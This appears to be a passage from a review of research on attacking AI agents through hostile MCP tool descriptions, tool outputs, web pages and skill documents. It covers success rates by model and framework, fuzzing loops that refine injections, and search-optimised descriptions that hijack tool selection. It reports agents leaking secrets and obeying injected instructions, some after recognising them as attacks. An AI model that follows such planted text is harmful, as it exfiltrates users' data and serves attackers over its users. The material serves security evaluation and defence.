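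In a real attack, the 1,067 calls to dummy tools might have been the most damaging, because the attacker runs the server that hosts those tools and would receive whatever the agent put in the arguments. Shaikh and Montaruli don't report how many of these calls contained the secret. If all of them did, the secret would have leaked in 1,322 trials, or 14.3%.

The 8.1% and 2.8% figures also have the wrong denominator for a leak rate. They are percentages of all scored trials, including those from scenarios that never direct the agent to a web tool. A fairer rate would use as its denominator only the trials in which the attack directed the agent to send the secret through a tool that could deliver it.

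The 290 file reads are weaker evidence of harm because the contents stay with the agent unless a later call sends them out. An agent might also open a planted file just because it is looking through the folder. Trials without an attack would show how often that happens, but the researchers did not run any.

Shaikh and Montaruli checked their programs by reading 1,259 transcripts by hand, covering every disputed verdict and a control sample. They report that their judgements agreed with the programs' verdicts, but give no agreement rate. They also searched the transcripts of failed attacks for any case where the agent sent the secret marker to another destination, and found none. Both this search and the main check look for exact text, so they could miss a leak if the agent altered the secret before sending it.

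The researchers ran all the trials twice. The overall success rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and no framework's rate changed by more than 1.6 points. Individual results were less stable, and 635 trials (6.5%) got a different verdict in the second run. If all of those were switches between success and failure, about 15% of the attacks that succeeded in one run failed in the other. A single trial is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular attack works on a particular model. In practice, a hostile description stays in the context for every request, so an attack that fails once may get many more chances.

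### Which attacks worked

The overall rate of 22.9% includes attacks other than hostile descriptions. The researchers class 26 of the 45 scenarios as "tool poisoning", which uses the description field. These succeeded in 1,460 of 5,359 scored trials, or 27.2%. The other 19 scenarios, which include attacks through tool outputs and other metadata fields, succeeded in 16.9% of trials. The 27.2% rate is the better figure for comparisons with other studies of hostile descriptions.

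The "parameter binding" class has the highest rate, at 51.9%. Shaikh and Montaruli classify it under argument injection, so it is probably similar to argument tampering, the most successful pattern in MCPTox. However, the 51.9% comes from a single scenario. Each scenario has at most 12 × 18 = 216 trials, and this class has 208. By the same arithmetic, eleven of the fourteen classes in the results contain only one scenario, so ranking the classes largely means ranking individual attack texts.

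Some of the class names also imply more than the trials tested. In the scenarios for "streaming injection" (22.5%) and "notification injection" (10.0%), the description says that a streaming or notification channel is involved, but the researchers sent nothing through those channels, so the rates measure whether models believe such claims.

The least successful attacks hid their instructions in invisible characters and failed in all 209 trials. At the other extreme, descriptions with hostile text in Chinese or German succeeded in 66.0% of trials. Shaikh and Montaruli take this as a sign that safety training is weaker outside English. That may be right, but these descriptions also used official-sounding wording, so the rate doesn't isolate the effect of writing in Chinese or German.

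### What the frameworks change

In nine of the twelve set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. These nine include the set-up without a framework, at 25.3%, so most frameworks made little difference on average. The three exceptions are AG2 at 4.6%, Pydantic AI at 16.6% and smolagents at 34.4%. None of the three inspects tool descriptions, and the low rates for AG2 and Pydantic AI are unintended effects of their designs.

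Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 of the scenarios, the malicious server reuses the name of a legitimate tool, so the framework stopped the attack before the model read anything. The researchers scored the 250 affected trials as failed attacks. Attacks succeeded in 123 of the other 492 trials (25.0%), in line with the other frameworks. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't protect against a hostile tool with a unique name.

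In AG2, the model wrote the outgoing calls that the hostile descriptions were meant to trigger, but the part of AG2 that carries out calls usually did not send them. No request from AG2 reached the logging server, and 24 of the 37 successful attacks on AG2 were file reads. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for security on this basis, since a different configuration would send the calls. It is also unclear whether AG2 would have completed the same kind of call for a legitimate purpose, so it may have been safer only because it completed fewer outgoing calls of any kind.

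In smolagents, the model writes Python code and sees each tool as a piece of code with a comment attached. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models learn to resist attacks placed in the usual structured tool definitions and that this resistance carries over poorly to code. They did not test that explanation separately.

The other frameworks had similar results partly because of how the experiment was set up. Five frameworks, including smolagents, normally fail or drop one of the tools when two share a name. The researchers wrote code that merged the two tool lists first and kept the malicious version. This let them test all 45 scenarios, but it also removed an obstacle that some of the 14 attacks that reuse a tool's name would have met in ordinary use. Developers who use these frameworks without such code might see lower rates.

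Individual models also varied more across the nine similar set-ups than the averages did. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was 10.2 points, and the largest was 36.5 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. Each rate comes from at most 45 trials, so one trial moves it by about two points, but a gap of 36.5 points is roughly 16 scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli's chi-squared test found no sign that the nine pooled rates differed (p = 0.91). The test treats the trials as independent, although every set-up faced the same models and scenarios. A test that compared matching trials could detect smaller differences.

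### Differences between models

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored trials | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
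| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The choice of model matters far more than the choice of framework. It also affects whether the user hears about the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 refused openly and cited the poisoned description in 223 trials, or 42% of those scored, whereas in MCPTox no model refused more than 3% of attacks. Recognising an attack does not always prevent it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call.

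Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 70.9% in MCPTox, where its rate was the second highest. The studies used different attacks and success checks, which may account for the gap. Or DeepSeek-R1 may seldom have got as far as calling a tool in this experiment. Its success rate was identical in all nine of the similar set-ups, which means at most two successes in each, since there were only 19 in total. Gemma 3 shows the same pattern. A model that struggles to make structured calls would produce such results whether or not it resisted hostile text.

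A low attack success rate could mean that the model resisted, that it couldn't use the tools or that the framework broke. Shaikh and Montaruli could have distinguished these by giving each agent the same requests with harmless tool descriptions and counting how often it completed them, but they acknowledge that they did not measure this baseline. The newer Claude models openly refused, which is at least some evidence of resistance. These trials don't show that DeepSeek-R1 or Gemma 3 is safe.

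The study is also limited to about a quarter of the frameworks that support MCP, and each trial contains only one user request. The success checks are built to detect leaks, so they provide little evidence about attacks that corrupt data or disable a service. Every model faces the same scenarios, which extend published techniques, so some developers may have trained their models on similar attacks. Eight of the model names have no fixed version, so a later run could use updated models under the same names.

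### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that more capable models are often more susceptible to tool poisoning because they follow instructions better. Shaikh and Montaruli raise the same concern, but some of their results support it and others go against it.

Anthropic's newer models were much harder to attack than its older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had rates of 14.5% and 12.5%, while Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were all below 2%. In contrast, Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7%, higher than both its predecessor, Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), and the smaller Ministral 3 14B (34.3%). Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also had a higher rate than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a much lower rate than the company's open model, GPT-OSS-120B.

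These trends are compatible if an attack has to clear two hurdles:

P(success) = P(the agent accepts the instruction) × P(the agent can carry it out, once it has accepted)

More capable models are more likely to carry out a hostile instruction successfully once they accept it. A weak model may accept the instruction and then write a faulty call, or lose track of the secret before sending it. How likely a model is to accept the instruction depends on how its developer trained it to treat instructions from outside the conversation. With little of this training, more capable models will be more vulnerable, but with enough of it they can be less vulnerable, as seems to have happened at Anthropic.

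The 2025 claim therefore reasonably describes models with little resistance, but it isn't a general rule. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that each developer's investment in safety training is the main predictor of resistance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure investment and inferred it from the rates themselves. A better test would also need each model's capability score and its success rate on the same tasks without an attack. Even the Anthropic comparison is harder to interpret than it looks, because the provider's content filter stopped some of Fable 5's trials before the model answered.

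### The laboratories' own figures

Model developers also publish results on prompt injection, usually in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, accounts of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, and an outside benchmark that includes a Google model. None of these figures separates attacks through tool descriptions from attacks through tool outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, whose system cards the blogger thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

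As described, the tests seem to mainly cover attacks in tool outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in content that an agent processes during a task, such as an email. Anthropic's detectors, called probes, inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The test results can't replace tests of hostile tool descriptions, because a model such as GPT-5 can resist nearly all attacks of one kind in tool outputs and still follow many commands in tool descriptions.

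The security company Gray Swan built the outside benchmark by selecting 1,804 attacks from public competitions and applying them to 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. When the attacker had 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 1.0%. This 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest 15-attempt rate, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not quite even, because Anthropic's general safety filters were active and other companies' models may not have had extra protection.

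Attack success rates can depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, so a single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate the risk over many attempts.

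TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results for OpenAI's models from August 2026. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. It failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that reaches the model through a tool. That is about 75 times the rate for direct attacks. The two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, failed against 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks.

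OpenAI had issued an earlier card for the same models in June. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Sol scored perfectly in that card against known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, but scored 0.910 on a harder test of search and function calls. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 9% succeeded on the harder test. The scores are grouped by product feature, so "function calls" could cover hostile text in either the tool's description or its output.

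Anthropic also reports tests in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Gray Swan later built a stronger version with longer training. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
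| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These are harsh conditions, since a real attacker could rarely practise on the exact target. The rates also partly reflect another model's behaviour, because when a filter detects a risky cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. All of the stronger attacker's successes in the Fable 5.1 test came from answers by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the filter could have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

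Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in that test, which implies that nearly nine in ten of the attacks it faced succeeded. Only 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded against the same model. The gap shows that a model can resist almost all of a fixed set of attacks and still be easy to manipulate for an attacker who can search for what works. It doesn't show how much practice alone would help someone writing a hostile description, because the two tests differ in channel and task as well as in the attacker's skill.

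## Fuzzing of agents and tools

Fuzzing automates the kind of practice Gray Swan's trained attacker relied on. A fuzzer runs many inputs and builds on the ones that cause failures or new behaviour. Most fuzzers for agents change something other than tool descriptions, so their results mainly show how much a search can find and are only indirect evidence about tool poisoning.

### The fuzzing loop

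Suppose a tester wants to know whether text on a web page can get an agent to open the user's calendar when the user asked only about the weather. A fuzzer would go through five steps:

1. *Seed.* The fuzzer starts with a few texts, often known attacks that people wrote by hand.
2. *Mutation.* It changes one of them, for example by having a language model shorten, expand or rephrase it.
3. *Execution.* It puts the new text on the page, gives the agent the weather question and lets the agent run.
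4. *Feedback.* It records what the agent did, including whether the calendar opened.
5. *Selection.* It keeps the text if the result was useful, then picks one of the kept texts to mutate next.

The loop repeats until the fuzzer has used up its budget, which may be a time limit or a number of agent runs.

If nearly every attempt fails, a record of successes and failures does little to guide the search. Fuzzers for ordinary software also use code coverage, which shows the branches each input reached. An input that reaches a new branch is worth keeping even if nothing broke, because a small change to it might get further. Code coverage works poorly for agents, because an agent can run almost the same code whether the model decides to read a file or overwrite it.

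Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, replace code branches with the sequence of tools that the agent calls. Their fuzzer keeps an unsuccessful text if it leads to a sequence that no earlier run produced. The text then earns one mutation for each of three things: a new tool, a new transition from one tool to another, and a new sequence as a whole. In an invented example, all earlier runs produced the sequence "search, read", and four more runs follow in this order:

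| Tools called | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Mutations earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search, read | no | no | no | 0 |
| search, read, calendar | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| read, search | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| search, read, search, read | no | no | yes | 1 |

The real fuzzer also records each call's arguments, which the example leaves out. Some of the novelty the fuzzer rewards will be due to chance, since a model can choose different tools when it is given the same text twice.

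The feedback still raises VeriGrey's success rate. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's tasks with feedback and 59.6% when Zhang, Kang and colleagues switched it off. The drop was largest on hard tasks, from 43.3% to 21.6%. Hard tasks usually take several steps, so the fuzzer can detect more partial progress.

### What the published fuzzers change

PromptFuzz (2024), an early fuzzer for prompt injection, tested language models rather than agents with tools. Its successors differ in which part of the system they mutate.

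Three of them change text that an agent reads during a task. VeriGrey and *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) mostly change tool outputs, though AgentVigil was also tested on web pages. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) works entirely with web pages.

Other fuzzers change the user's request. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks for requests that an agent gets wrong because a tool's documentation is faulty. AgentFuzz, from *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), looks for requests that exploit flaws in an agent's code. It is different from AgentVigil, which Cohen calls "AgentFuzzer". *ChainFuzzer* (2026) generates requests that take an agent through a chain of several tools.

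Fuzzers built for MCP servers mostly test the server, not the model. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) mutates the arguments that a tool receives. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) rewrites prompts until a dangerous value reaches a sensitive operation in the server's code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) sends servers malformed messages, which it calls "protocol fuzzing".

| Fuzzer | What it changes | What counts as a finding | Budget |
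|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz, by Milev and colleagues | User requests | A tool error or a wrong answer | 3,297 requests for errors, 2,521 for wrong answers |
| AgentVigil, by Wang, Siu and colleagues | Tool outputs and web pages | The agent carries out the attacker's task | 10 rounds, with 3 or 10 new texts in each |
| AgentFuzz, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues | User requests | The attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation | 5 minutes per operation |
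| In-browser fuzzer, by Cohen | Web pages | The agent takes a planted action, such as clicking a link | Results given up to round 10 |
| VeriGrey, by Zhang, Kang and colleagues | Tool outputs, and skill documents in one study | The agent carries out the attacker's task | 100 agent runs per user task, 20 per skill |
| ToFu, by Ananto and colleagues | Tool arguments | The tool breaks a security rule that its description implies | 60 seconds per tool |

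None of the six fuzzing studies mutates MCP tool descriptions. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) runs a similar loop on hostile tool descriptions, and one of its searches ended with a success rate above 80%, but it refines a single attack and returns only the best description it finds. The fuzzing study closest to tool poisoning is VeriGrey's test of skill documents.

### Fuzzing tool outputs and web pages

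AgentVigil scores each text by its success rate, plus a bonus for achieving attack tasks that earlier texts had not. It chooses what to mutate next with UCB1, a standard rule for dividing effort between promising candidates and neglected ones:

priority = average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of selections so far, n is how many of them were of this text or its descendants, and c sets how strongly the rule favours rarely selected texts.

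On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the benchmark's own handwritten attacks succeeded in 38% of tasks. The seed texts that Wang, Siu and colleagues had collected reached 63%, and fuzzing raised that to 71%. Better seed texts therefore account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained, and fuzzing for the other eight. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for web agents, the paper's text gives 36%, 54% and 70% for the same three stages with GPT-4o, but its results tables give 60% after fuzzing. If the tables are right, fuzzing added six points there instead of 16.

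Against o3-mini, the best texts from the AgentDojo search succeeded in 65% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks. They transferred less reliably to other models. The success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 28% to 43%, but the fuzzed texts did worse than the handwritten ones against GPT-4o (19% compared with 25%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4% compared with 8%). Fuzzed texts may therefore fail against a new model just because the fuzzer adapted them to a different one.

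Zhang, Kang and colleagues ran VeriGrey separately on each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. A user task had about nine attacker's tasks on average, and the score is the share of these attacker's tasks that the agent carried out at least once.

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

VeriGrey's baseline is a fuzzer that ignores tool sequences. The researchers wrote it themselves, taking inspiration from AgentVigil, because AgentVigil's code was not public. The baseline mutates every text once and starts from one fixed attack template, so it lacks the large seed collection that accounts for most of AgentVigil's gain over handwritten attacks. VeriGrey beat this simple fuzzer, but the results don't establish that it would beat AgentVigil.

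VeriGrey's mutations contribute more to its score than its feedback does. The mutations tie the attacker's task to the user's request, and without that rule the score with GPT-4.1 fell to 44.0%. Each model wrote the mutations used against it, so differences in score don't only reflect how well the models resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a lower score because it resisted better or because it wrote weaker attacks.

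A weak fuzzer can make a defence look better than it is. Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call, using a third of the user tasks. The defence cut the baseline's score from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%.

VeriGrey was also tested on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, using a malicious MCP server whose security scanner returned hostile output. It achieved nine of the attacker's ten tasks, and the baseline achieved six. The test used a single user request, so the difference of three tasks is weak evidence about coding agents in general.

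Cohen tested AI browsers and browser assistants by generating pages with hidden instructions and checking whether the agent took a planted action, such as clicking a hidden link, which makes false alarms unlikely. The products blocked all the simple template attacks, but by the tenth round of mutation even the best failed in 58–74% of cases. Page summaries were the riskiest feature, with a 73% attack success rate. Cohen also gives a formula for how often attacks from a strong model succeed by round i, 1 − e^(−0.23i). It implies about 90% by round ten, which is hard to reconcile with the 58–74%, so the finding that failures increase over the rounds is more reliable than the exact size of the increase.

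### Fuzzing skill documents

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026, uses add-ons called skills. Each skill combines a script with a document that explains what the script does and how to use it. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill. A skill document is like a tool description because a stranger writes it and the agent relies on it to decide what to do.

From 74 published skills that security scanners had flagged, Zhang, Kang and colleagues picked ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the agent's log. With each of the three models tested, the agent followed the malicious instructions in only one of the ten original documents. VeriGrey then had up to 20 agent runs per skill to find a version whose malicious instructions the agent would follow. It succeeded for all ten skills with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

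As in Gray Swan's tests, resistance to fixed attacks did not carry over to refined ones. It is less certain how much of the increase came from the mutations, because the study did not include a simpler fuzzer for comparison here, and running the original documents 20 times might also have produced a few more successes.

The rates may not carry over to MCP either. Eight of the ten attacks were requests to install malicious software. Setup instructions are a normal part of a skill document, but they would look more out of place in the description of a weather tool.

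*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes a fuzzer that chooses each mutation by how far the previous attempt got the agent towards the targeted operation. If the agent loaded the document but never reached the operation, the fuzzer rewrites the instructions. If the agent reached the operation but didn't pass along a harmless marker, the fuzzer rewrites the input that most likely controls the argument. A fuzzer for tool descriptions could use the same distinction, because an attack can fail when the agent ignores the hostile description or when it calls the tool the attacker wants with the wrong value.

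Other work on skills looks for problems that can occur without hostile text. *SkillFuzz* (2026) tests combinations of skills, and *No Attack Required* (2026) looks for skills that violate their own specifications.

### Flaws in the code behind agents and tools

In AgentFuzz's tests, the user is the attacker. The fuzzer looks for requests that make an agent pass dangerous input to a sensitive operation, such as running code or querying a database. It traces the code backwards from each such operation and has a language model write a request that should lead there. It then ranks requests by this score:

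F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is a rating from 0 to 10 of how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of the target. D is 1 divided by the remaining distance to the target in the code, and P is a penalty for choosing the same request or route repeatedly. Since D normally can't exceed 1, S can count ten times as much as D. This weighting suits agents because their models choose tools by what the tools appear to do.

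Liu, Zhang and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agents containing 828 sensitive operations. It found 34 flaws in 14 agents with no false alarms, and they confirmed that an attacker could exploit all 34. AgentFuzz's initial requests found 25 of the flaws, and mutating those requests found the other nine. LLMSmith, an existing tool that analyses code without running it, found ten of the same flaws and raised 332 false alarms. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* uses a similar method to find requests that exhaust an agent's resources, and reports 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

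ToFu derives rules for testing a tool from the tool's description. If a file tool should stay within one folder according to its description, ToFu tries arguments that point outside that folder and checks which files the tool opens. An ordinary fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss this flaw because the tool returns the forbidden file without crashing.

Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 open-source MCP servers and verified 253 bugs in 118 of them. The largest groups were 115 cases in which a tool returned unsafe text without neutralising it, 64 in which it reached files outside its permitted area, and 58 in which an input could forge log entries. These bugs could make argument tampering more damaging, since an attacker who controls an argument might reach files that the tool should protect. But ToFu sends the arguments itself, so the study doesn't measure how often a hostile description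 could get a model to send them.

### Faulty documentation is not an attack

ToolFuzz comes closest to testing the wording of tool descriptions, but it varies the user's request, not the description. To find tool errors, it looks for arguments that break the tool, then has a model write a natural request that would lead an agent to use them. To find wrong answers, it asks the same question in several ways and flags cases where the agent's calls and the tool's results are inconsistent and a model also judges the answer implausible.

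One fault involved a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. When the user asked for papers from 2020, the agent put the year among the search words and got a paper from 2024. The tool's documentation didn't mention that PubMed has a special format for dates.

Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods that asked GPT-4o to write test requests, one from the documentation alone and one from the documentation and the tool's code. Manual checks confirmed 622 requests that produced wrong answers for ToolFuzz, against 11 and 15 for the simpler methods, though 46% of the requests that ToolFuzz flagged were false alarms. The paper's main result, that ToolFuzz finds 20 times as many failures, applies only to wrong answers. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct tool errors and the simpler methods found 38 and 42, but ToolFuzz needed only between a ninth and a sixth as many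 requests.

The findings are useful to people who write documentation. When the researchers had a model revise a command-line tool's documentation using the failing requests, the agent's success rate on file tasks rose from 21.5% to 30.4%. It rose to 25.4% when the model revised the documentation without those requests.

A survey of accidental faults in tool descriptions can't show how often a model would obey text added by an attacker, or how common malicious authors are. A developer who forgets to explain a date format leaves the agent without information it needs, and the user's task usually fails. An attacker adds text to make the agent do something specific, and may want the user's task to succeed so that nobody notices. A model that follows documentation closely might make fewer accidental errors but be easier to attack.

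### Failures found, success rates and coverage

Failure counts depend on what the researchers treat as one failure. ToolFuzz's 622 failing requests could include many with the same cause, such as the missing date format. Ananto and colleagues began with 508 candidate bugs, then rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates. Counts also depend on how much the researchers tested, and don't show what share of all the flaws a fuzzer found.

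Liu, Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz, which found 34 of 35 known flaws. But most of those flaws were known because AgentFuzz had found them. When the researchers checked 83 of the 794 operations that AgentFuzz had cleared, they found one real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all 794, and its recall would be about 78%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single flaw, but the sample is still a better guide to recall than the list of known flaws.

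Fuzzing studies often report the share of attacks that succeeded at least once, which rises with the budget. VeriGrey had up to 100 runs to spread over an average of 8.7 attacker's tasks, or about 11.5 runs each. If every run had an independent 10% chance of success, the fuzzer would achieve about 70% of the tasks:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^11.5 ≈ 0.70

The calculation only shows why VeriGrey's 70.7% isn't comparable to the 72.8% that MCPTox reported for o1-mini, which is a share of individual trials. The 10% is not an estimate of VeriGrey's success rate per run, because real attempts aren't independent and a fuzzer is supposed to improve as it goes.

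"Coverage" has several meanings. In ToFu, it is the amount of tool code that ran. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), which fuzzes agents' stored memories, defines it over the finite set of mutations available from the current seeds, because the number of possible questions is unlimited. In AgentVigil, it reflects how many attack tasks the texts have achieved, which makes it the only one of the three that directly measures successful attacks.

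A fuzzer can reach high code coverage and still leave important behaviour untested. In ToFu's longer runs, 73% of tools reached 90% of their final coverage within a minute. Yet about 63% of the servers that other analysers flagged and ToFu did not either failed to start, hung or rejected every input before their main code ran.

Repeated runs can also report similar totals but different bugs. In three full runs with the same settings, ToFu reported 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. A developer who fixes everything found in one run will probably see new bugs in the next.

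## Descriptions optimised by automated search

Several studies apply a loop like a fuzzer's to the tool description itself. The attacker can't see what users will ask, so the search uses a set of likely requests and looks for the description that succeeds on as many of them as possible:

score of a description = requests on which it succeeds ÷ requests tried

The search scores each version of the description with a model the attacker can run. It returns one description that should also work on requests outside the set, whereas a fuzzer collects many different failures.

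Papers often combine tool selection and cross-tool poisoning, two goals that need separate figures. An agent may pick the attacker's weather tool without being misled. It has no ordinary reason to overwrite a file when the user asked to read one, so that call is much better evidence that the description worked.

Four of the five studies concern tool selection. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built ToolHijacker to attack agents with large tool libraries, where a retriever shortlists a few tools and the model then chooses among them. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests competition between five tools that do the same job. In *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's tool also asks for personal details. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, October 2026) introduces a new search method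 and compares it with ToolHijacker and the Attractive Metadata Attack. The fifth, *MCP-ITP*, is about steering other tools.

| Study | Models tested | Test set | Limit on the search | Test requests kept out of the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker, by Shi and colleagues | 8 | 7 tasks in each of two datasets, 100 requests per task | About 750 versions, each tried on 5 requests | Yes |
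| ToolTweak, by Sneh and colleagues | 6 | 50 tools, 100 requests each | 10 versions, each tried on 100 requests | No |
| Attractive Metadata Attack, by Mo and colleagues | 4 | 10 scenarios | A maximum number of rounds | Not stated in the main text |
| *Spoofing the Toolbox*, by Dai and colleagues | 5 | Apparently 47 tools in each of two benchmarks, 3 requests each, plus multi-step tasks | 300 rounds of up to 10 versions | Yes |
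| *MCP-ITP* | 9, in 12 settings | 548 cases | 15 versions | Yes |

### Why a selection rate needs a baseline

Suppose an agent has five equivalent weather tools, one of them the attacker's, and no preference among them. Over 100 requests, it will call the attacker's tool about 20 times by chance. If it calls the tool 60 times after a search has rewritten the description, the selection rate is 60%, but the new description accounts for only 40 of those calls. Sneh and colleagues divide the gain by the room there was for improvement:

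normalised improvement = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (100% − rate before)

In the example this is (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 50%.

Real agents have preferences even between identical tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two tools with the same description. It correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. The researchers therefore ran every later test in both orders. Names also affect the choice. Sneh and colleagues balanced the order and found that Qwen2.5-7B chose a tool with a 1 in its name over an identical one with a 2 in 72.6% of trials. The measured rate at which an agent chooses the attacker's tool with a neutral description is therefore a safer baseline than one divided by the number of tools.

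In Dai and colleagues' main test, the agent sees ten tools, but only the attacker's and one benign tool can do the job. By chance, the agent would therefore pick the attacker's tool close to 50% of the time, not 10%. The rate is slightly below 50% because the agent sometimes picks an irrelevant tool. Without an attack, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly on 81.7% of requests in TSABench, the researchers' own benchmark, and 91.3% in MetaTool, an older one. If the agent split those choices evenly between the two suitable tools, the attacker would get about 41% and 46%. The study's two template attacks scored between 43.3% and 48.2%, so they had little or no effect.

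The study's other results also need to be compared with chance. When the researchers added two more suitable benign tools, the attack's success rate fell from 88.7% to 75.9%, but the chance rate fell from about 50% to 25%, so the margin over chance grew. With three malicious tools against one benign tool, the success rate was 95.0%, but chance alone would give about 75%.

### What search adds to tool selection

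Dai and colleagues report that their optimised descriptions succeeded 88.7% of the time in TSABench and 87.9% in MetaTool on Llama 3.3 70B, the model they used for the search. Each rate was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the better template on the same benchmark. The average success rate over six tests, some with 20 tools or several steps, was 83.2%.

Part of that gain reflects weak templates. One template only wrapped an ordinary description in a tag marking it as important, which gave the agent no reason to prefer the tool. Faghih and colleagues added one stock sentence of praise, without any search, and GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When they combined several fixed edits, the edited tool was used more than 11 times as often as the original. The conference version, published later that year as *Tool Preferences in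 Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), extends the tests to 17 models.

Sneh and colleagues compared their search with a fixed passage of praise adapted from that work. The fixed passage did better on five of the six models.

| Model | Original description | Fixed praise | ToolTweak search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 68.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 89.5% | 50.7% |
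| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 56.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 61.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 38.1% | 34.0% |

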